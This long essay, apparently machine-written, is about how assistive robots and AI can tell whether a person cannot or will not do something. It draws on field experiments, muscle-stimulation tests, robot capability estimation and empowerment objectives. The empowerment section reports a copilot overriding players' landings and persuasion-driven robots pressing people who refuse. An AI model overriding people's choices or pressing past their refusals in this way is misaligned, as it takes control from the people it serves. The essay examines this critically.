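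The researchers ran the experiment in 60 villages in the state of Odisha between 2014 and 2018. In half the villages, they gave temporary factory jobs outside the village to an average of 24% of the men who did casual work. In the other half, they hired between one and five men. The jobs lasted two to four weeks, and they chose the workers at random from those who signed up.

In the slow months, the men who stayed behind took the vacancies. Their rate of paid employment rose by 5.4 percentage points, or 38%, while wages and the total number of days worked for local employers stayed the same. So at least a quarter of the available labor had been unused because there weren't enough jobs. In busier months, wages rose by 5% and local employment fell by 22%, as we would expect if few people were waiting for work.

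Some of the men who took jobs had looked busy before. Self-employment in the slow months fell by 24% among those who had signed up for the outside jobs but not received one, which suggests that at least that much of it had been a substitute for paid work. Standard survey questions about unemployment did not detect this. If the researchers had used the method of India's national survey, they would have concluded that the hiring had no effect on unemployment in the slow months. Answers to a different survey question did match the experiment, so the problem is with particular questions rather than with asking people in general.

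The design doesn't change what the remaining workers want or what they can do, and none of them works at the outside job sites. An AI could copy it if the building already had a small lift that was always full. It could arrange for some of the regular passengers to meet elsewhere for a week. If Ben then rode up to room B, he had probably been waiting for a place. But this works only when other people are the obstacle, and keeping others off the stairs would not make them easier for Ben to climb.

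### From a group to one person

All three experiments compare averages. In the first phase in Seattle, suppose that help never stopped a family from moving to a high-opportunity area. Then 15.4% of families would have moved to one anyway, 37.8% would have moved only with help, and 46.8% wouldn't have moved even with it. So the probability that help would have moved a family that stayed away without it is

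0.378 / (1 − 0.154) = 0.45

The experiment gives this figure for a typical family but doesn't show which families it applies to. When a family with a navigator moved, nobody could tell whether it would have moved without one. The 46.8% may also include both families that preferred other neighborhoods and families that still couldn't find a landlord who would take them. An AI could use such a result as a starting probability for Ben, but would need evidence about Ben himself to refine it.

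One way to tell inability from unwillingness is to test the same person with and without a reward. School psychologists do this when a child does badly at reading or arithmetic. *The Role of Assessment in Identifying Effective Teaching Interventions* (2013) notes that such assessments typically aim to separate skill deficits from performance deficits. A child with a skill deficit hasn't learned to do something, while a child with a performance deficit has learned it but doesn't do it. More practice would help a child who hasn't learned the skill, but it might only bore one who has.

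A form called *Can't Do/Won't Do Assessment* has the teacher offer the child a reward for beating an earlier score on a test of similar difficulty. If the score rises by at least 15% and reaches the cut-off for an acceptable score, the problem is motivation. If it rises by that much but stays below the cut-off, the child needs help with both motivation and skill. If it rises by less than 15%, the problem is skill.

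Suppose a child correctly reads 40 words a minute and the cut-off is 60. If the child is then offered a reward, a score of 44 would point to a lack of skill, 50 to a lack of both skill and motivation, and 65 to a lack of motivation alone. The test takes minutes and, unlike any of the larger experiments, gives a result for each child.

That answer is uncertain, though. If the child's day-to-day scores have a standard deviation of 5 words, the child has about a one-in-five chance of gaining 6 words, or 15%, by luck alone. The chance is higher for children a teacher picks because of a low score, since some of them were having a bad day. A child who has the skill can also seem to lack it, either because they don't want the reward or because they get so nervous about winning it that they lose their place. Several tests with and without a reward would reduce the effect of luck, but would not help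 if the child never cared about the reward.

### Stimulating the muscle directly

Even a child who wants the reward or an adult in a strength test may hold back. Physiologists can check for this without relying on the person's motivation. They ask the person to tense a muscle as hard as possible, then stimulate the muscle or its nerve with a brief electric pulse. If the force rises, the person wasn't using all of the muscle's strength. The physiologist P. A. Merton developed this method, called the interpolated twitch technique. *Muscle Fatigue Affects the Interpolated Twitch Technique* describes it as the gold standard for measuring how fully people can activate their muscles.

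Researchers usually compare the extra force with the force that the same pulse produces in the resting muscle:

activation = 1 − (extra force during effort / force at rest)

If a pulse produces 40 newtons at rest and adds 10 during the person's strongest effort, activation is 75%. If it adds nothing, activation is 100%. Researchers could apply this check to the strongest grip measured at the start of the effort-based choice tasks for apathy. But the percentage is only a rough guide to how much strength is in reserve. *The Non-linear Relationship between Muscle Voluntary Activation Level and Voluntary Force* explains that the extra force with this technique comes from parts of the muscle that the person's own effort hasn't recruited, but that it doesn't shrink in a straight line as effort increases.

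*Voluntary activation failure is detectable in some myositis patients* applied the technique to people whose thigh muscles had stayed weak after an inflammatory muscle disease. In some of them, stimulation produced extra force during a supposedly maximal effort, so muscle damage couldn't explain all of their weakness. Other researchers have found the same in people with chronic fatigue syndrome and fibromyalgia. Healthy people can reliably reach their maximum if they have practiced and can see their force on a screen, so a person's first attempt at the test may understate what they can do.

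Extra force can appear even when a person is trying. Pain or fear may hold them back, or a stroke may have damaged the pathway that carries signals from the brain to the muscle. A patient with a damaged pathway could try as hard as possible and still leave most of a healthy muscle idle. The technique therefore shows whether the limit lies in the muscle or in what controls it, which doesn't settle whether the person is unable or unwilling.

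Tired muscle can also give a misleading result. *Muscle Fatigue Affects the Interpolated Twitch Technique* describes an experiment in which researchers tired single mouse muscle fibers with repeated stimulation. An extra pulse then produced a relatively larger response than before. In a person, researchers would have taken this as a sign that the brain was driving the muscle less, but these fibers were not connected to a brain, so the change came from the muscle itself.

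The technique is most useful when the pulse adds no force to Ben's hardest push, because his thigh muscles would then be at their limit and no prize or encouragement could get more out of them that day. If the pulse added a lot of force, he might be able to climb with treatment for pain, training or a better reason to try, and the AI would have to find out which. Climbing also takes balance, breath and a knee that bends, so full strength in his thighs wouldn't prove that he could get to room B.

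## Assistive robots that test what a person can do

An electric pulse can show how much force is left in Ben's thigh, but a robot that works alongside people can simply ask someone to do something and see whether they manage it. A probe is any request, offer or changed situation designed to reveal whether a person can do something.

In active testing, the robot assigns a probability to each possibility for what the person can do. It picks the request it expects to learn the most from, updates the probabilities based on the result, and picks again. When a task comes up, it uses these probabilities to decide whether to help.

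Suppose a visitor can climb somewhere between 0 and 15 steps before she has to stop, and the robot considers all 16 possibilities equally likely. If it asks her to climb 15, she will probably fail, and it will learn only 0.34 bits on average. If it asks for 8, she has an even chance, and either result rules out half the possibilities, which gives the robot one bit. If she manages 8, it asks for 12 next, and otherwise it asks for 4. Four requests like this are enough to find her limit. They are efficient because she is as likely to fail each one as to succeed, but a failed attempt on a staircase can cause a fall.

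### Mapping where an arm can reach

In *Knowing When Not to Help*, their study of robot caregiving, Liu and colleagues apply active testing to reaching. They describe a posture *q* of the right arm by four angles, three at the shoulder and one at the elbow. A function *f*(*q*) is positive for postures the person can reach and negative for those they can't:

*f*(*q*) = box(*q*) + Σ ± bumpₖ(*q*)

The box term gives each joint its own lower and upper limit. But joints affect each other. For example, someone may be able to straighten the elbow with the arm down but not with the arm raised. The 30 bump terms represent such effects by adding or removing postures around particular combinations of angles.

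Measuring all of this separately for each user would take far too many requests, so the researchers generated a large set of artificial users and trained a neural network to summarize each one's reach in 16 numbers. They used simulations of weak muscles and evidence from 270,000 rehabilitation articles to give similar impairments similar summaries. The robot's belief assigns each artificial user a probability that the real user has the same reach.

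The robot asks the user to attempt a posture and records success or failure. For artificial user *i*, the model gives the chance of success as

*P*ᵢ(success) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*f*ᵢ(*q*)/*γ*))

where *γ* sets how gradually success gives way to failure at the edge of the person's reach. The robot averages this chance over all the artificial users, weighted by its belief, and asks for a posture where the average is close to 50%. It avoids postures similar to those it has already tried. After each attempt, it multiplies every artificial user's probability by

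(chance that this user would have had the same result)^*η*

and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The exponent *η* is less than 1, which stops a few results from settling the matter too early.

The amount of help then depends on the posture a task requires:

help = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*f̄*(*q*)/*γ′*))

Here *f̄* is the average of *f* over the robot's belief, and *γ′* sets how sharply help rises from near 0 for postures well within reach to near 1 for those well outside it. This rule ignores how uncertain the robot's belief is. If half the likely artificial users could reach a jar easily and the other half couldn't get near it, the robot could give the same help as if all of them could only just reach it.

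In computer tests, Liu and colleagues scored each estimate by its overlap with the true reach, which is the volume they share divided by the volume that at least one of them covers. They took the true reach from a model fitted to earlier measurements of people wearing braces. The overlap was about 0.50 after 20 requests and 0.65 after 100. The model's best possible score was about 0.70. Spreading requests evenly over all postures gave an overlap of only about 0.10. Because errors in the four angles multiply, even an estimate that covered 84% of each joint's true range and nothing outside it would score 0.50.

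The researchers also tried starting from a written description of the user's condition, such as limited shoulder movement after an injury. A language model used the rehabilitation articles to turn the description into likely joint limits.

| Starting belief | Overlap at the start | After 10 requests | After 20 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All artificial users equally likely | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
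| Results of six evenly spaced requests | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Written description | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The description alone was nearly as useful as ten physical tests. This comparison may have used easier cases than the main one, since 0.80 is above the main comparison's best possible score of 0.70. Descriptions also have limits. *GRACE* (2025) predicts people's range of motion from clinical assessment scores without testing them, but could not significantly distinguish between users with the same mobility condition. A robot can learn from a description what is typical of Ben's illness, but it would still have to test Ben to find out how he differs from other patients.

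### Help with a sandwich

Ten students wore resistance bands to imitate weak arms and made sandwiches with a robot arm. Each student first attempted 20 postures. In one condition, the robot moved an ingredient only if it predicted that the student couldn't reach it, and then placed it at the estimated edge of the student's reach. In the other conditions, it placed ingredients too close, placed them too far away, or always moved them near the student.

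The students retrieved all four ingredients when the robot used its estimate of their reach. They rated this condition 3.6 out of 5 for physical engagement, significantly higher than when the ingredients were too close or the robot always helped. They rated its physical workload at 3.4, compared with 4.4 in what was presumably the condition with ingredients too far away, although the paper's label is ambiguous. Task times did not differ significantly.

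In a second task, the researchers tightened the bands to imitate fatigue. When a student failed to grasp a cube, the robot tested their reach again and moved the cube to the nearest place it estimated they could reach. The researchers did not compare this with any other method.

These results suggest that a robot can leave people more to do without making them fail. They don't show whether such help prevents learned non-use, because the students had healthy arms and took part only briefly.

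The students also had no reason to hold back. The robot asked them to attempt each posture, and when they failed to get an ingredient that it predicted they could reach, the researchers encouraged them to try again. The model therefore counts every failure as evidence of inability. Suppose Ana can climb all 15 steps but doesn't feel like it. A robot that assumed she was trying would ask for 8 steps, then 4, then 2, then 1. After four refusals, it would conclude with certainty that she couldn't climb even one.

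### Learning ability during shared work

A robot can also estimate ability without setting tests. Sun, Cohn and Leonetti (2023), in *Online Human Capability Estimation through Reinforcement Learning and Interaction*, describe one that guides a person through a building. It can drive fast or slowly, and can ask the person to open doors that offer shortcuts. It first practices in simulation with people who have every combination of abilities, and learns the best behavior for each combination. With a new person, it continues to learn by trial and error and compares its own behavior with what it learned in simulation:

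*P*(*c* | robot's actions) ∝ *P*(*c*) × Π *π*\*(*a* | *s*, *c*)

Here *c* is a combination of abilities, and *π*\*(*a* | *s*, *c*) is the probability that the best behavior for *c* would include action *a* in situation *s*. Π multiplies these probabilities over all the robot's actions. If the robot has learned to drive slowly, the person probably can't walk fast.

The robot starts with a probability of 0.8 that the person has each ability. If the probability for an ability falls below a threshold, the robot stops using actions that require that ability. In a scavenger hunt, a real robot estimated four abilities, including walking fast and telling red from orange. After hundreds of actions, its estimates were correct for all three reported combinations of abilities.

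This spares people special tests, but the robot learns only whether its requests help. It can't tell someone who won't open doors from someone who can't, because both affect its route in the same way. The method could also reinforce its own mistakes. Once the robot stops asking Ana to open doors, it takes the long way round, and it may then count those detours as more evidence that she can't open doors.

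In *Getting to Know One Another*, Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020) estimate goals and abilities together. In their experiment, a person and a robot filled a shopping list that only the person had seen. The person could not pick up a bottle of cleaning agent, and the robot could not pick up small sweets. The person could signal that they wanted an item but couldn't pick it up. Ben could do the same by pointing to room B and shaking his head, which would tell the robot both what he wanted and what he couldn't do.

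The robot treats ability as the chance that an attempted action succeeds, and updates its estimate only after an attempt or a signal. If a person leaves an item alone, the robot doesn't count that as a failure to pick it up, though it may be evidence that the item isn't on the shopping list. The estimate of ability carries over to the next round, while the list changes. The researchers recruited 28 people and excluded four for failing a consistency check. Participants who worked with this robot scored higher in the last three rounds than those whose robot had no model of ability.

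*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) begins with a household robot whose partner avoids part of the home. The partner may be unable to work there or may be leaving it to the robot on purpose. The paper's program generates many possible combinations of abilities, simulates how the team would work with each, and keeps those whose simulations resemble what happened. An early version compared the person's behavior with a single ideal plan and often rejected the correct combination, because people rarely follow an ideal plan. A later version compares the person's behavior with up to 50 plans.

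The researchers tested both versions on 225 games of Overcooked, a cooking game, played by 15 people whose characters lacked some of ten abilities. The later version got 27% to 39% of the abilities wrong, depending on the type of character, and the earlier one got 46% to 75% wrong. But two of the three types apparently lacked just three abilities each, so a program that assumed everyone could do everything would have got 30% wrong for those types, compared with the later version's 29% for one and 27% for the other.

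The program also starts with the team's goal and the value of each action. But many strategies worked about equally well, so knowing people's abilities would not have been enough to predict what they did. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a similar dependence when they infer a robot's limits from how it carries objects with another robot. They note that nobody can infer physical capability from arbitrary behavior, so they assume a model of how the robots choose their actions.

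### Assuming ability and estimating willingness

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, make the opposite assumption. Their robot, MICoBot, treats people as fully competent but possibly unwilling to help with household jobs. A language model reads the conversation so far and estimates the probability *p* that the person will agree to a request. The robot then compares the cost of doing a job itself with

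cost of asking = *α* × (time the person needs) / *p*

where *α* is how much more the person's time is worth than the robot's. Suppose a job would take the person 30 seconds and the robot 120, and *α* is 2. If *p* is 0.9, asking costs 67 and the robot asks. If *p* is 0.3, asking costs 200 and the robot does the job itself.

In trials with 18 people, MICoBot and its partners completed 78% of tasks, compared with 28% when a language model made the decisions alone. Dialogue raised the share of MICoBot's requests that people accepted from 55% to 86%. In one conversation, the robot asked a user to open a package with scissors. The user replied that there were no scissors on the table and suggested that the robot open the package, but agreed to open it if the robot fetched the scissors. The user's apparent reluctance was partly due to the missing scissors.

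If Ben said he would rather not carry a tray upstairs, MICoBot would lower its estimate of his willingness. It might then try to persuade him, because it cannot represent the possibility that he is unable to do it.

A definition of capability can also remove the distinction between inability and unwillingness. Mandischer, Usai and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Capability-Based Control Distributions of Human-Robot Teams Through Capability Deltas*, measure the gap between what a job requires and what a team can do, so that a robot can fill it. They assume that people want to do the job, but they count willingness among the resources a capability requires, and say that someone without those resources lacks the capability. By this definition, Ana is unable to climb the stairs whenever she doesn't want to. That may be good enough for keeping a production line running, but it would get Ana a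 lift even if she could climb the stairs and just didn't want to.

| Robot | What it takes for granted | How it would probably interpret Ana's refusal to climb |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The person tries | She can't |
| Sun and colleagues | Able people nearly always cooperate | She can't, if she often refuses |
| Lee and colleagues | The person acts consistently toward a goal | Her goal lies elsewhere, unless she signals that she can't |
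| Tisnikar and colleagues | The robot knows the shared goal | She can't, unless another good plan avoids the stairs |
| Yu and colleagues | The person can do everything | She won't |

### What a failure proves

To allow for both explanations, let *a* be the probability that a person is able to do something, and *t* the probability that they try when they are able. If someone who tries and is able always succeeds, then after one request without success

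*P*(able) = *a*(1 − *t*) / [*a*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *a*)]

In Sun and colleagues' simulation, people who can open doors refuse 5% of the time, so *t* is 0.95. As with the bonus in room B, a success proves ability whatever the value of *t*, but a failure is stronger evidence of inability the more often able people try. The table starts from even odds that the person is able.

| How often able people try | Chance of ability after one failure | After three failures |
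|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% |
| 10% | 47% | 42% |

The last column assumes that people make a new decision each time the robot asks. If half of able people would instead refuse every request, the chance stays at 33% no matter how many times the robot asks.

This model also changes what can be inferred from Ana's four refusals. If able people try half the time and decide separately on each request, the chance that she can't climb even one step is 33%. If instead half of all people refuse every request, that chance is only 12%, and the chance that she can climb at least 8 steps is 47%, almost the same as before the robot asked.

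Willingness also affects which request the robot should make. Liu and colleagues' robot asks for the posture whose result is hardest to predict. If people sometimes refuse, that could be a posture everyone can do but only half will, such as waving at the robot, and the result would reveal nothing about ability. The robot should instead choose the request that reveals most about ability after allowing for refusals. If half of people can do a task and able people attempt it half the time, each request provides 0.31 bits of information about ability, less than a third of what it would provide if everyone tried.

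### Telling a refusal from a failed attempt

The easiest remedy is for the robot to ask, after an unsuccessful request, whether the person couldn't do it or would rather not. Liu and colleagues object that people can describe their broad limitations but not every posture they can reach. That is a good reason to test how a person can move an arm, but a weaker reason to test whether they can climb stairs, since a single answer may be enough.

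People can also choose what to demonstrate. Gao, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Show Me What You Can Do*, studied the reverse situation, in which a robot shows people where its arm can reach before they clear a table together. The robot keeps a model of what the viewer believes and chooses movements that correct the viewer's mistakes. In an online study with 202 people, viewers' estimates of the robot's reach were 65% more accurate after four such demonstrations than after ordinary movements. The demonstrations were informative because the robot chose them to reveal its limits. Similarly, an action missing from Ana's log doesn't suggest that she can't do it, but it would if she had been trying to show a robot everything she could do. However, viewers' ratings of how easily they could tell where the robot could reach were only weakly related to their accuracy, so a robot shouldn't treat a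 person's confidence as proof that a demonstration worked.

Offering a choice of help can show both what a person wants and what they find difficult. A robot could offer to fetch something from room B, accompany the visitor up the stairs or do nothing. A visitor who asks for company probably wants to go up and finds the stairs difficult. One who chooses nothing may be Ana, or may be Ben on a day when he doesn't want anything from room B. People also seem to like having a say. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), all but two participants preferred being able to tell the robot which parts of a task to do, and cited a greater sense of control.

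The robot could also offer a prize, so that more able people try, or look for signs of effort. Signs of effort help when people do try. Suppose able and unable people each try half the time, and the robot can tell an attempt from a refusal. A failed attempt shows inability, while a refusal leaves the chance of ability at 50%. The 33% figure is a weighted average of these two cases. But if people who know they can't climb never try, everyone who doesn't climb will have refused, and the chance stays at 33%.

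A human helper in *DYAD* (2026), a collection of recordings of people assembling a gearbox, followed a similar rule. The helper gave people 5 to 10 seconds to correct themselves and stepped in after they visibly stalled. A pause can also come from boredom or thought, so a robot using this rule would still need to ask.

None of the robots in the table estimates both ability and willingness to try. Lee and colleagues come closest by estimating goals and abilities together, and Li and colleagues' 2026 wearable robot also estimates intention and capability jointly. But someone may want an item and still refuse to pick it up when a robot asks. Tisnikar and colleagues suggest modeling capabilities and preferences jointly in future work.

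Active testing can also reveal what a person wants. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a robot that steers toward situations where a person's next action will best distinguish between possible goals. The robot needs a ready-made policy for each goal that specifies how the person would act on it.

A robot could estimate willingness by mixing in requests that it knows the person can fulfill. If Ana agrees to nine out of ten of these but doesn't climb the stairs when asked, there would be a 9% chance that she can climb them. That figure would be too low if she readily does easy things but refuses tiring ones.

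### What testing costs the person

Tests near the edge of someone's ability are tiring, and fatigue can change the ability the robot is trying to measure. If the robot always chooses requests that the person has a 50% chance of completing, 20 requests will produce about 10 failures. A student wearing resistance bands can easily dismiss these failures, but they may give a person recovering from a stroke a reason to stop using the arm.

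A test is worth its risk only if the result could change what the robot does. Suppose leaving Ben without a lift is a loss of 10, giving Ana an unnecessary lift is a loss of 4, and the robot estimates that a visitor is equally likely to be able or unable to climb. Without a test, it should order the lift, with an expected loss of 2. A test would remove all of this loss if able visitors always tried to climb, but only half of it if they tried half the time, so the test is worth at most 2. If the test carried a 5% chance of a fall, and a fall were a loss of 50, the expected harm would be 2.5, so the robot should order the lift without testing.

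Testing can also be insulting. Ana may resent having to prove she can climb stairs, especially if the robot doesn't ask younger visitors to do the same. If she refuses for that reason, the robot will learn less about her ability and may wrongly conclude she can't climb. Building tests into useful activities may help. *Active Perception of Upper-Limb Functional Mobility through Human-Robot Handovers* (2026) describes a robot that, during handovers, presents targets in positions chosen to reveal how a person's arm moves. But someone handed a cup in an awkward place may not realize the robot is measuring them, so it should explain what it is doing and let them opt out.

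A robot learns more from a person's failure if it has pressed them to try, which gives it a reason to keep pressing after they refuse. MICoBot's higher acceptance rate is useful when someone is hesitating over a minor chore, but the same persuasion could hurt someone who refused because the movement was painful. *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for robots that interact with people, checks that a robot stops when someone declines its help and doesn't press the offer. A robot that tests ability should also accept a refusal, even though it will learn less about what the person can do.

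The results are private too. A map of where Ben's arm can reach, updated every day, is a medical record, and his employer or insurer could learn from it that he was getting weaker before he had told anyone. Estimating willingness could require even more personal data, since Yu and colleagues suggest using tone of voice and facial expressions to improve their estimates. That would mean recording Ben's moods as well as his movements. For a decision about a lift, the robot needs to store only whether he can use the stairs, and can delete the rest.

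## Whether empowerment avoids inferring goals

A robot that estimates whether Ana is willing to climb is already estimating something about what she wants. Researchers turned to empowerment partly to avoid such estimates. Their claim to have avoided them could mean that an AI doesn't need to know what a person wants at the moment, that it doesn't need to know what people tend to want, or that it doesn't need to separate what people want from what they can do. An AI could sensibly order Ben a lift without knowing where he wants to go this morning, but it would have more trouble if it didn't know whether he avoids the stairs by choice.

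### The case for leaving goals out

The boldest argument for empowerment, which AI safety researchers have debated since 2022, is that an AI could help nearly everyone without a detailed model of anyone's values by giving people more health, knowledge, money and influence. People's final goals differ, but almost any long-term plan goes better with these. Supporters add that values change. An AI that learned Ben's tastes at 30 could be badly wrong about them when he was 70, but he would probably still benefit from good health and savings.

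Heitzig and Potham more cautiously adopt the working hypothesis that a "completely goal-agnostic approach" is enough to make an AI useful as well as safe, but their AI still needs a goal-conditioned policy for each person.

### What the reward theorem guarantees

*Empowering* someone and giving them what they want are different aims, and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves a link between them. For a long enough horizon,

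√*E* ≤ (*β*/*e*) × *J*

Here *E* is effective empowerment, *β* is the rationality parameter and *e* is about 2.718. *J* is the reward people get, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all the reward functions they might have. An AI that raises *E* raises the minimum possible *J*. If *β* is 5, an effective empowerment of 1 bit (0.69 nats, the unit the formula uses) guarantees an average reward of at least 0.45.

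The proof first shows that Ana's actions can't give more information about the distant future than they give about her reward. Taking the stairs today has no lasting effect on where she will be next year, because she can always walk back down. It helps predict where she will be only because it reveals something about what she likes. The proof then shows that a Boltzmann-rational person's actions reveal little about their reward unless they can expect a lot of it. So the AI never has to infer anyone's reward, but the theorem depends on behavior revealing it.

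The theorem assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational, but someone who takes the ramp out of habit is not. It also assumes that every state is reachable, which is true for Ben only if the AI has some way of getting him upstairs. The proof requires that people can return from wherever they go, so it doesn't cover irreversible decisions. It also assumes that rewards are spread evenly over all possible states of the world.

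Even when all this holds, the theorem gives only a lower bound on reward. Ana's effective empowerment is 0 bits, so the theorem guarantees her nothing, yet she is exactly where she wants to be. An AI could also raise the lower bound while the reward people actually get falls toward it. And because *J* is an average over possible rewards, a change that raises it can still be bad for Ben.

### What a person wants now

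An AI can often help without knowing a person's current goal, as Du and colleagues' robot did when it freed a person trapped by blocks. But ignoring the goal limits how it can help. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) notes that methods that correct a person's individual actions, without inferring the task, do not plan over a sequence of subtasks. An AI that doesn't know where Ben is going can keep the way to both rooms clear, but it can't know to pack his bag for a meeting.

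A more serious problem is that people often want to give up options. When Du and colleagues gave too much weight to the spread of end states, their Lunar Lander copilot tended to override the player's attempts to land and keep the craft hovering, because a craft in the air can reach more places than one on the ground. Critics of empowerment worry that an AI could obstruct any decision that commits a person to something, such as joining a submarine trip or being tied to a tree in a protest. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* raises the similar concern that an AI might discourage people from having children because parents with a young child have fewer choices of holiday.

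Supporters blame the short horizon. A craft with limited fuel must eventually land or crash, so an AI that looked far enough ahead would see that landing keeps more options open. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2022) reports an experiment that supports this. An assistant that looked only a few steps ahead blocked its partner from entering a tunnel because the partner would have had few places to go inside, even though a large reward lay at the far end. An assistant that planned further ahead got out of the way.

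A longer horizon causes other mistakes, though. An AI that planned decades ahead might always prefer that Ben save his money rather than spend it on a good dinner. Supporters accept that empowerment is a guide only to the long-term part of what people want, and nobody has shown where the long term should begin.

Heitzig and Potham's measure handles landings better because landing can be one of the possible goals. An AI that never let anyone land would make that goal unattainable and lower its own score. Their robot would ask for confirmation before an irreversible action. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and each step of delay makes the result worth 1% less. The person's capability for the outcome they want is then 0.89 if the robot obeys at once and 0.96 if it asks for confirmation once. A second confirmation isn't worth the delay.

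An AI can therefore keep a person's options open without knowing their current goal. When the person wants to use up an option, the AI needs at least an instruction, and it has to treat that instruction as a reason to let them.

### What people tend to want

Channel capacity doesn't refer to goals, so, as with the eight lamps, an AI can raise it without helping the person. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example in which a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One assistant blocks all four goals but lets the person flip any of seven unrelated switches. Another freezes the switches and lets the person reach any of the goals. Capacity is 9 bits with the first assistant and 3.7 bits with the second, so an AI that maximized capacity would block the goals.

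A measure that ignores goals also can't detect a miswired control. Suppose someone swapped the buttons in Ben's lift, so that A took him to room B and B took him to room A. His presses would still determine where he went, so his capacity would still be 1 bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version of this for the information that a person's path reveals about their goal. In their example, an interface gives people the outcome they want 90% of the time. Swapping the outcomes leaves the information at 0.9 bits but reduces the chance of success to zero. Ben would notice the swapped buttons after a ride or two. Critics have imagined a worse case, in which a machine encrypts a person's every action and uses the result to decide the future of the universe, giving that person enormous influence but no way to bring about anything they wanted.

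One remedy is to give the AI a list of goals, but somebody has to decide what goes on it. Suppose the list has eight goals for room A, one for each lamp that could be lit there, and only one goal for room B. With Heitzig and Potham's formula, and ignoring delay, Ben has 3 bits without a lift and 3.17 with one. The lift seems to be worth 0.17 bits, instead of the 1 bit it would be worth if each room were a single goal, because the programmer divided room A more finely. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this kind of distortion and suggest making every possible state of the world a goal. That removes the separate list, but somebody still decides how finely the AI's model divides the world into states.

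The reward theorem has the same weakness. If rewards are spread evenly over these nine states, eight ninths of the average reward is in room A. According to the paper's appendix, other distributions need a correction term, which favors states that are more likely across the rewards people might have. An AI can't calculate that term without knowing something about what people tend to want.

Knowledge of people's goals can also enter through the data. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* argues that empowerment favors actions that help the most people, without assuming anything about a particular person's goal. But its assistant's estimate of what is predictable is based on what programmers usually write, which depends on what they usually want to build.

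An AI therefore needs some view of which goals matter. This requires much less than knowing Ben's private wishes, and Heitzig and Potham expect the statistical knowledge in language models to be enough. The main risk is to people with unusual goals. If room B were a prayer room that one visitor in fifty wanted to use, an AI that weighted goals by their popularity would place little value on giving Ben a way in, even if he wanted to pray there.

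### Where goal inference comes back

Separating what people want from what they can do is harder to avoid. To learn a goal-conditioned policy from behavior, an AI needs records of what a person did when they had each goal. The building's log records where people went but not what they were trying to do, so someone or something has to label each trip with a goal.

The easiest way to label a person's goal is to assume they wanted the outcome they got. Suppose the visitor with the bad knee wants to go up to room B on 40 days and manages it on 30, so her capability for room B is 0.75. If the AI labels her trips by where they ended, it will count 30 attempts to reach room B, all successful, and put her capability at 1. It will count the other ten trips as successful attempts to reach room A. The same labels would hide Ben's inability, because every trip on which he gave up on the stairs would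 count as a successful trip to room A.

Inferring the goal from the person's behavior instead would be circular. Taking the ramp suggests a wish to be in room A only if the person could have taken the stairs, so the AI would need to know the person's ability to choose the goal label it uses to estimate that ability. Heitzig and Potham avoid learning people's actual goals partly because behavior does not identify those goals. For the same reason, everyday behavior is a poor source for the policy their measure requires.

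Ruiz-Serra and colleagues encounter this problem when they look for something an AI company could monitor in its logs. They propose comparing how often people attain the goal they are pursuing with how often they would attain it by chance. This avoids estimating what people would do with goals they don't have, which the researchers say can't be done from a log. But someone still has to record which goal each person was pursuing, and the researchers warn that the result is only as good as these labels.

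The only reason effective empowerment needs no labels is that it doesn't separate what people want from what they can do. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents it as an advantage that the method helps people reach the states they want rather than all states. The AI picks up those wants from the person's current behavior, so Ana's unused ability to climb adds nothing to her score.

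People can supply the labels themselves. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies tasks in which several actions serve the person equally well, so a robot that only watches the person work can't fully determine the goal. If the person instead picks the action that best signals their goal, and the robot interprets it as a signal, one step is enough. The paper tests this on a simple block-building task. Signaling this way is a promising source of labels for what someone wants now, but it can't produce records of Ana trying to reach a room she has never wanted to visit.

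### Fences and mistakes

A model of what people would do also has to include their mistakes. A fence at the top of the stairs takes an option away from a toddler, but most parents would call it help. Critics argue that an AI can recognize the fence as help only if it has a model of human irrationality, and that building one is most of the difficulty of aligning AI with human values.

Supporters reply that the AI should calculate the child's options from its own understanding of the world, not the child's. It would then know that a bad fall could leave the child with far fewer options for life. This only partly answers the objection, because how often the child falls depends on how the child behaves. Channel capacity assumes the best possible choice of actions, and a toddler who always chose the best action would never fall, so the fence would only restrict the child.

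The critics are right that the AI needs to predict mistakes, but this is fairly easy for a fence that keeps a child from falling, because the AI can count falls without deciding whether the child wanted to fall. Their argument is stronger for an adult who stays in a miserable job, since the AI would have to judge whether staying was a mistake, a preference or the result of having nowhere else to go.

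### Shelves, jobs and meetings

A robot can learn about some of a person's abilities without inferring their private goals. The length of Ben's arm and the range of his shoulder largely determine whether he can reach a shelf, whatever his reason for reaching. A robot can also ask him to touch the shelf, as Liu and colleagues' robot asked people to attempt postures. The request then specifies what he should be trying to do. The robot has to assume that he is trying, but it doesn't need to infer why he might otherwise want to reach the shelf. Data about other people can provide a starting estimate, especially if they have reported what they wanted to do and whether they succeeded.

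These methods work less well as the obstacles become less physical.

| Ability | Measuring the body | Asking the person to do it | Data about other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a shelf | Nearly settles it | Works if they try | Good first guess |
| Climbing stairs | Helps, but can miss pain and fear | Works if they try, but they may fall | Good first guess |
| Leaving a job | Says almost nothing | Too costly to test | Mixes obstacles with wants |
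| Speaking up in a meeting | Says almost nothing | The request may remove the obstacle | Mixes obstacles with wants |

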